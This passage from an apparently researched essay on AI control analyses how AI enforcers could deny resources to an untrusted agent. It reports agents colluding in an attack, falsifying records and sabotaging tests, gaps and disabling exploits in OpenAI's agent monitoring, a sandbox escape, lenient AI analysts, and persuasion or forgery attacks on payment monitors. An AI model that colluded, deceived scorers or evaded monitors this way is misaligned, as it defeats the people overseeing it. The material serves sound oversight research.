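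The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents sabotaged their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little left to lose.

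More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the research would be widely useful and a general inclination to help their "peers". According to one of its researchers, OpenAI had also trained the models to collaborate in certain cases. This could partly explain why the agents joined, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

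This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without being paid or told to. Drexler expects large numbers to make collusion harder, but this group kept growing, probably because several of the other conditions on his list favored cooperation. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and they could communicate freely. The LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. The attack went ahead without it, so a denial regime would have needed that agent to raise an alarm as well as decline.

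The incident does not show collusion by overseers, because no monitor agreed to help the agents fool the scorer. METR estimates that about 7 percent of the agents in its data falsified some of the record of their own actions, in what appeared to be small tests. Their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. For a denial regime, this points more to the risk of unreliable evidence than to the risk of disloyal enforcers, since an honest enforcer could reach the wrong conclusion from such records.

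Collusion was a more direct concern in METR's own investigation. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its three investigators to read, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. METR says it could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied or presented a misleading picture, and that reading about agents that colluded might have made them more likely to do so. It noticed no specific case of lying but is not confident that it would have caught one.

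It did notice leniency. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR found no evidence that either analyst was lenient on purpose. Poor judgment, which METR often found in the analysts' other work, could explain it. But a bank that relied on such an analyst to review Larkfield's account would get a misleading report whether or not the leniency was deliberate.

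### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

People have long experience of breaking up collusion among companies. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest an AI version of each. Their work is conceptual, and they did not test the proposals as a whole.

Sanctions correspond to *P* in the model. An operator could lower an AI system's reward during training, take away its tools or its access to other systems, or exclude it from valuable work temporarily or permanently. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and others in which learning programs set prices on competing platforms. The programs normally learned to collude, but collusion fell almost to zero as the researchers increased a penalty for prices above the market average. The programs were trained with that penalty, whereas a threat to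 punish an enforcer already in use works only if the enforcer cares about the punishment.

The threat also has to apply to an identifiable culprit. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1 percent of a sanctioned model's parameters and present it as a new model with a clean reputation. It can also be hard to tell which part of a system or its training led to the collusion, or whether the collusion was intended. If an operator punishes every sign of coordination, enforcers may stop sharing legitimate warnings, and one provider might never learn that another has refused Larkfield.

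Leniency programs set conspirators against each other by offering immunity to the first one that confesses. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion. A regime could make the same offer to enforcers. If the enforcers at Larkfield's bank and cloud provider were both colluding, each would risk the other reporting first.

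Offering immunity and a reward for coming forward works better against collusion between enforcers than against a deal between one enforcer and the agent. Immunity for the agent would make little sense if it let the agent keep its resources. An enforcer could still come forward after accepting the agent's offer, as long as the reward exceeded what it expected to gain by staying silent.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. The authorities promise to compensate the first program that leaves a cartel for any revenue it loses if the others punish it. In theory, they never have to pay, because the promise gives every program an incentive to leave first. An equivalent promise for enforcers might guarantee that an informer keeps its position if other systems retaliate.

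Informers may make false accusations against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Their evidence may be summaries or probabilities that nobody can check. A system that learned to collude through training might not represent its behavior as collusion, in which case it would have no collusion to report.

Monitoring raises *p*, but monitors have trouble telling an agreement from a coincidence. Two enforcers trained on the same data may approve the same front company because they make the same mistake. Idowu and colleagues suggest combining checks triggered by suspicious patterns with random ones, so that colluding systems cannot predict when they will be checked. They also warn that operational agents could corrupt the AI systems that carry out these checks, so those systems would need oversight too.

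Markets can be designed to make collusion harder to arrange. Regulators often prefer sealed bids to open auctions because sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection. Operators of AI systems could limit free-form messages, delay information about other systems' decisions, and shuffle or disguise identities to prevent stable partnerships. A denial regime could assign each order to an enforcer at random, so that Larkfield would not know which one to approach. It could also hide the customer's name from the enforcer when the decision did not depend on it, which might reduce the favoritism toward familiar partners that the peer-preservation experiments found.

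These measures sometimes conflict. Restricting messages may make a bribe harder to arrange, but it can leave an enforcer with no safe way to report one. A regime that wanted informers would need to let them contact people through a channel that other AI systems could not read or block. The enforcer would also have to believe that those people would keep their promise once they had its evidence, and would still be in charge when the reward was due.

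## How much enforcer failure denial can survive

Enforcers will make mistakes, and some may be corrupt, but a single failure does not always give the untrusted agent what it needs. Larkfield's rental takes about five steps, and an enforcer could stop it at any of them. A bank opens the company's account, the cloud provider accepts it as a customer, the provider approves the order, the bank releases the payment, and the provider lets the job keep running.

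### The chance of passing every step

Suppose enforcers inspect a share *c* of all steps, and an inspection catches a bad step with probability *d*. A bad step then gets through with probability 1 − *cd*. If one refusal ends the attempt, an agent that needs *n* steps succeeds with probability

(1 − *cd*)^*n*.

In Carlsmith's example of random checks, every inspection works, so *d* = 1. With *c* = *d* = 0.9 and *n* = 5, the chance that all five bad steps get through is 0.19^5, or about 0.025 percent (1 in 4,000), even though the enforcers let nearly a fifth of bad steps through.

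Only the product of *c* and *d* matters, so halving either the coverage or the catch rate would raise the agent's chance to about 7.5 percent. Skipping steps helps the agent even more. If it took over the account of an honest customer whose order the provider had already approved, it might have only the last step left, and its chance would be 19 percent.

The agent can also try again under a new name. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success reaches 1 percent after about 40 attempts and 22 percent after 1,000. Founding a company costs an AI agent very little, so many attempts are likely if providers don't share their refusals.

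### When one enforcer judges all five steps

The formula treats the five inspections as independent. They would not be if the bank and the cloud provider both rented the same enforcer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that this enforcer is corrupt, for whatever reason, and approves everything the agent submits. The agent's chance of success in one attempt is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00025 ≈ 1.02 percent,

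which is some forty times the original figure. Better inspections would barely reduce it. Even if the honest version of the enforcer never missed anything, the risk would still be 1 percent. Adding more steps would not help either, because a corrupt enforcer would approve those too.

Each new shell company gives the enforcer another chance to make an honest mistake, but the risk of corruption stays the same because every company faces the same enforcer. After about 40 attempts, honest error would be as large a risk as corruption.

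Honest errors may not be independent either. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running the same monitor again mostly gave the same result. Over ten runs, the monitor caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time. It caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, so its average catch rate was between 23 and 47 percent. If the runs had been independent, even the lower rate would have left only about 3 attacks undetected in all ten, rather than 20.

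This kind of dependence makes the formula too optimistic. For example, an enforcer might catch every step of half of all possible plans and no step of the other half. Its average catch rate is 50 percent, so the formula gives a five-step plan a 3 percent chance of success. The real chance is 50 percent, or higher if the agent knows which plans work. More generally, if all the steps share the same uncertain catch rate, the real risk is never lower than the formula gives for the average rate. An enforcer that grew more suspicious with each step could do better than the formula, but it would have to remember the earlier steps.

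The same problem affects a testing method that Carlsmith suggests. To test a five-step escape route safely, a red team (people or AI systems playing the attacker) can try each step separately, so that no single success opens the whole route. This could give a regime good estimates of the chance that each step succeeds, but multiplying them to get the chance of a full escape would still assume that the enforcer's failures at different steps were unrelated.

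### How much a monitor covers in practice

The best recent evidence about *c* comes from a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehavior. They could read the company's code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to know what fraction of the agents' work the system monitored, and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

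CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that this range covers traffic through one interface, the Responses API, and is quite uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 percent.

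With *d* still at 0.9, coverage of 94 percent would give a five-step plan about a 0.009 percent chance of success, and coverage of 75 percent would give it about 0.36 percent. These figures hold only if the gaps are scattered at random over an agent's actions. If the monitor missed everything done in certain jobs, an agent in one of those jobs could take all five steps unobserved. For an agent assigned to a job at random, the chance of success would be roughly 1 − *c*, or between 6 and 25 percent, however well the monitor judged the actions it covered. TD Bank's monitoring had gaps of this kind, since it left out entire types of payment.

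An agent might also be able to create a gap in monitoring. According to CNA, the exercise uncovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Random checks would normally be likely to catch an agent that needed a thousand bad actions, but not if it could hide them a few hundred at a time.

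These findings describe the system as of July 21, 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it. The company says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI also says it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations of its frontier models, as well as internal Codex use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Outsiders can check little of this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the full findings fill 61 pages, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact it.

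Fuller coverage also costs more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, monitoring Larkfield's 8,000 chips would take the equivalent of another 1,600, worth about $2.9 million over the month. A cloud provider that skipped the monitoring could charge less than one that paid for it.

A denial regime's coverage would probably be worse than OpenAI's, because it would have to watch strangers whose reasoning it could not read.

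### What the agent gets before the refusal takes effect

So far, a caught step has counted as a complete success for the regime. In practice, the agent keeps whatever it acquired before the refusal took effect. If it acquires resources at a rate *r*, the leak is

*r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every OpenAI research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue, so staff do not have to rely on the job to shut itself down. This is close to the regular permission that some proposals would require for chips.

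The 35 seconds are a maximum, counted from when Control Room receives the order to stop. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking each one, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results. The rest of a job's program may also keep running after the model has stopped, so a file transfer it had already started could continue.

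Detection and decision take much longer. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later. They had been unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Control Room would have fixed the mechanical failure, but someone would still have had to decide whether the run should stop.

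OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its newer monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Staff may then take up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Stopping the agents would account for about 1 percent of the roughly one-hour total.

The delays would mean very different losses if the customer were Larkfield:

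| Delay | Length | Output of Larkfield's 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum stop time | 35 seconds | 78 chip-hours |
| Detection in the replay, the longest review and the stop | About 1 hour | About 8,100 chip-hours |
| Alert to manual shutdown in September | About 2.5 hours | About 20,000 chip-hours |
| A US bank's deadline to report a suspicion | 30 days | 5.76 million chip-hours |

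Even 20,000 chip-hours is only about a third of one percent of what Larkfield wants. A regime that reacted within hours could therefore let many bad orders start and still work, as long as it recognized them soon afterwards, but one that took as long as a bank report would miss the whole rental.

Control Room also halts model output if the system itself goes down. In a research laboratory, this means some lost work. In a payment network, the same rule would block payments by every hospital as well as by Larkfield, and an agent that could crash the enforcer could shut down the economy without passing any inspection. Letting transactions through during a failure instead would give the agent a reason to cause one.

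### Whether a small leak can grow

A leak of 100 chips matters little unless the agent can earn enough with them to pay for more. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and the agent earns $3.00 an hour by programming on it, the agent can rent 20 percent more chips every month.

Call that monthly growth *g*, and suppose the regime finds and removes a share *h* of the agent's chips each month. If the agent has *S* chips now and gains another *ℓ* each month through fresh leaks, next month it will have

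*S* × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) + *ℓ*.

The outcome depends on whether (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) is above or below 1. With *g* = 20 percent and *h* = 30 percent, the product is 0.84. If 100 new chips leak each month, the agent's holdings level off at 100 / (1 − 0.84) = 625 chips. With *h* = 10 percent, the product is 1.08, and the holdings grow without limit, at least doubling every nine months.

The threshold in this example is *h* = *g* / (1 + *g*), or about 17 percent. A small decline in enforcement near this threshold has a very large effect. At 18 percent the agent would level off at about 6,250 chips, and at 15 percent it would never level off. A supervisor comparing monthly removal figures might not notice a drop from 18 to 15 percent.

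The regime can also lower *g* directly. If enforcers blocked half of the agent's attempts to expand, growth would fall to 10 percent a month, and removing about 9 percent of the chips would be enough. Blocking customers' payments might work better, because chips that earn nothing cannot cover their own cost. Slow enforcement gives the agent time to grow. In the four months that TD Bank took on average to close an account, an agent growing at 20 percent a month would double in size.

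No public measurement of *g* for a real AI agent seems to exist. The closest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), produced with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

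In the model's terms, those agents could probably have obtained a first leak, but *h* would have been high. This translation is rough because starting a hidden deployment is a different task from earning money and renting servers, as Larkfield does. Larkfield has to get past a bank, whereas an agent inside an AI company starts with access to valuable machines. But Larkfield can earn money openly and doesn't have to hide its computing from the chips' owners.

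The finding is also quickly becoming outdated. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. In August, OpenAI determined that its newer model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. An agent that can break into servers does not need to pass the checks on buying them, so for stolen computing power, *c* could be zero at every control point in the market.

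### One acquisition or a lasting supply

How many enforcement failures denial can survive depends on the agent's goal. Some agents might need to obtain resources only once. A single month on Larkfield's servers might be enough for an agent to train a more capable successor and copy it elsewhere. If Larkfield refused service the following month, it would be too late.

Against such an agent, the regime has to stop every attempt. To keep the total risk from honest error below 1 percent over 1,000 independent attempts, each attempt must have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. For a five-step plan, that requires *cd* to be at least 0.9, for example with coverage and catch rates of 95 percent each. But if one enforcer judged all five steps and had a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, that alone would use up the entire 1 percent allowance.

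An agent that wants to run a large organization for years is easier to contain, since it has to keep passing inspections. Suppose Larkfield must renew its rental every month and the enforcer catches only one bad renewal in ten. Larkfield's chance of going two years without being caught is 0.9^24, or about 8 percent.

But an interruption does not necessarily defeat the agent. With monthly renewals, Larkfield would keep its servers for about ten months on average. If it then needed a month to return under another name, it would have servers about 91 percent of the time. Daily renewals with the same weak enforcer would cut the average stay to ten days, and the agent would have servers only about 25 percent of the time. If the enforcer also caught half of the bad renewals, the figure would fall to about 6 percent. Frequent checks can therefore make up for a poor catch rate. Delaying the agent's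 return also helps, for example by sharing refusals between providers.

This works only if the enforcer has a real chance of catching Larkfield each day. An enforcer that can't recognize companies like Larkfield as a problem would make the same mistake every day, and a corrupt one would keep renewing Larkfield's permission until someone replaced the enforcer. A denial regime can survive frequent scattered mistakes against an agent that needs a lasting supply, but a single persistent failure could keep that agent supplied for years.

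## Whether different enforcers reduce the risk

If one mistaken or corrupt enforcer can keep an agent supplied for years, an obvious remedy is to have several different enforcers check the same order. Each might miss some orders, but Larkfield would then need an order that all of them missed. The more often the enforcers fail on the same order, the less this helps.

If three enforcers each let through 5 percent of the forbidden orders they see, and their failures are independent, 1 in 8,000 forbidden orders (0.05³) will get past all three. But if a fifth of each enforcer's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, such as a false entry in a company register they all consult, that cause alone will get 1 in 100 forbidden orders past all three, which is 80 times as many.

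Engineers use the same arithmetic for backup equipment in nuclear plants. If *n* enforcers each have a false-pass rate *p*, and a fraction *β* of their failures has a common cause, the chance that they all fail together is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*.

Adding enforcers shrinks only the second term, so the chance would still be 1 percent with ten enforcers instead of three. Cutting the shared fraction from a fifth to a fiftieth would lower the chance to about 0.11 percent with just three enforcers.

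Using different enforcers reduces the risk only if every order has to get past all of them. If each enforcer checks orders for a different provider and Larkfield can choose among the providers, variety increases the risk. Larkfield has a 64 percent chance of finding a lax provider among 20. That would fall to 5 percent if all 20 used the same enforcer and it always gave the same verdict, because if one provider refused an order, the others would too.

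### Why different enforcers miss the same orders

Enforcers can fail together even if they share no parts and no data, because some orders are hard for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In their model, each input has a difficulty *θ*, the chance that a newly written program fails on it. The teams work independently, so the chance that two programs both fail on that input is *θ*². The average over all inputs is

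E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. They fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero.

The effect can be large. Suppose an enforcer misses 1 percent of ordinary forbidden orders but 41 percent of the hardest tenth, so that its average is still 5 percent. Three such enforcers from teams that had never met would all miss

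0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³ ≈ 0.69 percent

of forbidden orders, about 55 times the figure for independent failures. An agent that had learned to send only hard orders would get about 7 percent of them past all three.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defense problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But some of the students had independently made the same mistake, and at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, around ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

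Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 and reached a more hopeful result. If the teams use different methods, an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so the programs could in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a false passport might fool every enforcer that reads documents but would not affect one that counts servers.

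### How alike language models are

AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so models from different companies may be more alike than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using the results of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

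Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that bought the best available enforcer from each of three companies would therefore probably get three with unusually similar blind spots.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, its simplest form is

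*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two enforcers that are each right 90 percent of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of orders. If this happens on 91 percent of orders instead, *κ* is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

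Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and still found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Harder questions explained little of the trend, so Eckhardt and Lee's mechanism is probably not the main cause. Goel's team calls its analysis of the causes preliminary, but suspects that switching to a different kind of neural network would not be enough to make the models' mistakes more varied.

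In the same study, models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Using an enforcer from another company therefore may not remove the leniency that models show toward their own work, because that leniency depends on how similar the enforcer and the agent are, whichever company made them.

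#### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers who use panels of AI judges have tried to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the usual estimate is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so as a panel they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. On one of its tests, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent.

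The studies disagree about how much a change of family helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. If two enforcers each missed 5 percent of forbidden orders, a correlation of 0.53 would mean that both missed

0.05² + 0.53 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.8 percent

of them. At 0.34 the figure would be 1.9 percent, and with independent errors it would be 0.25 percent. On these numbers, buying the second enforcer from a different family removes about a third of the joint failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, is more pessimistic. Neither the model family, the style of the prompt nor the training seed (the random starting point) was enough to explain the errors its judges shared.

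All these studies measured ordinary mistakes on quizzes and labeling tasks. An agent that looks for weaknesses might find ones that the enforcers share more or less often than they share these mistakes.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Enforcers might also come to share preferences, because developers often train one model on the output of another. Cloud and others reported in 2025 that this can pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the training text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names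 the teacher's.

In a denial regime, a secret loyalty might spread the same way, and a supplier who checked the training data would see only harmless text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found the effect in models that also process images, reports that teacher models in the original experiments could pass on harmful behavior as well as harmless preferences. The effect was particularly strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, the general-purpose model that a developer starts from. Two banks' models could easily be related in this way if their suppliers had both adapted the same free model.

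A different base model reduces this risk but may not eliminate it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of them for a trait to pass between them. It also found that a trait might pass from one model to another but not in the opposite direction.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a very common method that trains only a small add-on and takes less computation. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one test, the student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when its prompt opened with the same instructions as in training, but only 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. They conclude that this is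 an unstable way to transmit behavior.

A preference for wolves is also much simpler than a secret loyalty, which requires a model to recognize its beneficiary and hide the loyalty. The evidence that a loyalty could spread unnoticed from one enforcer to another is therefore weak. It still gives a regime a reason to ask suppliers which models produced their training data, since two enforcers with different brand names might have been trained on the same model's outputs.

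### Votes and vetoes

A regime with several enforcers also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It could give each enforcer a veto, go by the majority, or let an order through if any enforcer approves. The table below compares these rules for three enforcers that each have a 5 percent rate of both false passes and false blocks. In the columns marked "shared", a fifth of each kind of failure has a common cause.

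| Rule | False passes, independent | False passes, shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.01% | 1.0% | 14% | 12% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| One approval is enough | 14% | 12% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A veto's advantage over a majority vote depends largely on enforcers failing independently. If they do, a veto turns away about one honest customer in seven and lets through nearly 60 times fewer forbidden orders than a majority vote. If their failures have shared causes, a veto still turns away about one honest customer in eight but lets through only a third fewer forbidden orders.

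Correlated false blocks also hurt honest customers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Not all of these rejections were errors, since some applicants were presumably unsuitable. But a hospital that one enforcer wrongly refused could expect trouble with the others too.

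### An experiment on approving payments

The most direct test of these ideas is *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, by independent researcher Luca Zanolini (2026). In the study, an AI agent proposed to pay a supplier's invoice, and several AI monitors decided whether the payment should go ahead. Each monitor compared the payment with one of three sources: the emailed invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. Any one of these sources contained enough information to tell a correct payment from a fraud.

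He paired each of four small models that anyone can download (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with each of the three sources, which made twelve monitors. An attacker could tamper with one source, which only the four monitors using that source saw. The attacker could also write persuasive text in the note that the agent attached to the payment, which all twelve saw. Some attacks aimed to get a fraud approved (a false pass) and others to get a correct payment blocked (a false block).

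Zanolini's original model assumed that the same groups of monitors would fail in both directions, but his pilot study refuted this. He then wrote down new predictions, set the criteria for judging them, and tested them on new payments and new attacks. This second study had 6,560 test cases and about 112,000 verdicts.

#### Different causes for false passes and false blocks

Whether a monitor wrongly approved a fraud depended on which source it read. In 99.9 percent of the 3,120 fraud tests, no two monitors with different sources both approved the fraud. Part of this result is built into the design, because only four of the twelve monitors could see any given forgery. But a forged source could fool all four monitors that read it, so using four model families gave no protection against it. Persuasive text shown to all twelve monitors never reliably got a fraud approved.

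Stronger models did no better against forged records. Zanolini also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, though without fixing his predictions in advance. Opus and Astra gave 2,040 verdicts, which were wrong whenever someone had put false details in the source the model was reading, and right otherwise. A model with only one document cannot detect a good forgery, however capable it is.

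False blocks depended on how easily text could persuade a model to refuse. The second study used 38 texts written to persuade models to block payments, each targeting one or two of the model families. All 38, whatever their target, made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest of the four. Size did not predict resistance, since the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 45 percent of correct payments when Zanolini reused texts from the pilot. The pilot texts had no effect on Opus, Astra or Argon.

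Across both kinds of attack, sharing a source predicted well which pairs of monitors would fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70). Sharing a model family did not predict this (0.01), and neither did a pair's tendency to err together on ordinary payments (−0.11). The last result is a reason for caution about the studies of AI judges, because a low correlation on everyday mistakes may not predict well how two enforcers would perform against an adversary.

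#### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini then compared rules for combining the twelve verdicts. He tuned each rule on half of the attacks so that it approved at most 1 percent of frauds where possible, then tested it on the other half. The rates in the table are much higher than a bank would see on a normal day because they include many payments under attack.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
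|---|---|---|
| All twelve must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Seven of twelve must approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Five of twelve must approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Weighted vote, with more weight for accurate monitors | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers must have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Approvers must cover at least two sources and two model families | 0.1% | 5.2% |

The rule that counts sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 percent and was no safer. Zanolini had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and found one of 6.5, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 9.8.

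One forged source can produce four false approvals, so a plain vote count needs a threshold of at least five. But the most effective blocking attacks persuaded eight to ten monitors to refuse, leaving only two to four to approve a correct payment, so no threshold can both stop false payments and let correct ones through. Two approvals are good evidence that a payment is correct if they come from monitors that read different sources, because the attacker could forge only one source at a time.

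Requiring every monitor to approve was nearly useless, because any attack that kept a single monitor from approving blocked the payment. Zanolini also simulated an attacker who knew the rule and chose the most damaging of the 84 attacks against it. This attacker blocked 10 percent of correct payments under the source-counting rule, 60 percent under the weighted vote and all of them under the majority vote, but got no frauds past any of the three.

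Counting sources also limits the damage from an overcautious enforcer. When an invoice seemed to show traces of tampering, Opus refused 30 percent of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Suppose two monitors as cautious as Opus each read a source that looks suspicious, and a third monitor approves. If the two refuse independently, requiring two approvals lets 91 percent of correct payments through (1 − 0.3²), while requiring all three lets only 49 percent through (0.7²).

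#### When a rule can be both safe and usable

Zanolini calls a rule "safe" if it never approves a fraud and "live" if it never blocks a correct payment. Let *A* be any group of monitors that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and *R* any group that one attack can get to refuse a correct payment. A rule that is both safe and live exists if and only if no *A* and *R* together include every monitor.

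For example, suppose a regime has three monitors. One language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine, a fixed program that compares account numbers and amounts, reads the company's own record. One day, persuasive text makes both language models refuse a correct payment, so only the rule engine approves it. Another day, an attacker forges the company's record to match a fraud, and again only the rule engine approves. The three verdicts are the same on both days, so no rule for combining them can get both days right. If the regime pays when only the rule engine approves, it pays the fraud, and if it refuses, anyone who can plant text can stop honest payments.

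If a second rule engine replaces the language model at the portal, persuasive text can make only the invoice reader refuse, so a correct payment still gets two approvals. A forged record fools only the one reader that uses it, so a fraudulent payment gets only one approval and a correct payment still gets two. The rule "two must approve" is then both safe and live, as long as the attacker can forge only one source or plant one text at a time.

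The twelve monitors failed this test. One persuasive text, written with Gemma as its target, made ten of them refuse at least half of the correct payments. The two that mostly kept approving both read the invoice, so the regime could not distinguish that case from a forged invoice. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as he had committed to do in advance. When he added a rule engine that read the company's record, approvals again came from two sources, and the condition held for every attack he had measured. With this thirteenth monitor, the source-counting rule blocked 0.6 percent of correct payments, compared with 5.8 percent for the best vote count.

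Even with one rule engine, an attacker could block correct payments by persuading every language model to refuse and forging the record that the rule engine reads. To withstand *b* forged records and unlimited persuasion, a regime would need 2*b* + 1 monitors that nobody can persuade, each with an independent record, or three monitors for one forged record.

#### How far the result carries over to Larkfield

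The study is a single-author preprint about one invented task, and its exact percentages apply only to that task. Zanolini tested the large commercial models mostly with attacks he had written for the small ones. He also spent about $76 searching for attacks tailored to Opus, and a determined adversary would spend far more. Before running any attacks, he changed the monitors' instructions to reduce their mistakes on ordinary payments, which he thinks probably contributed to their good record on frauds.

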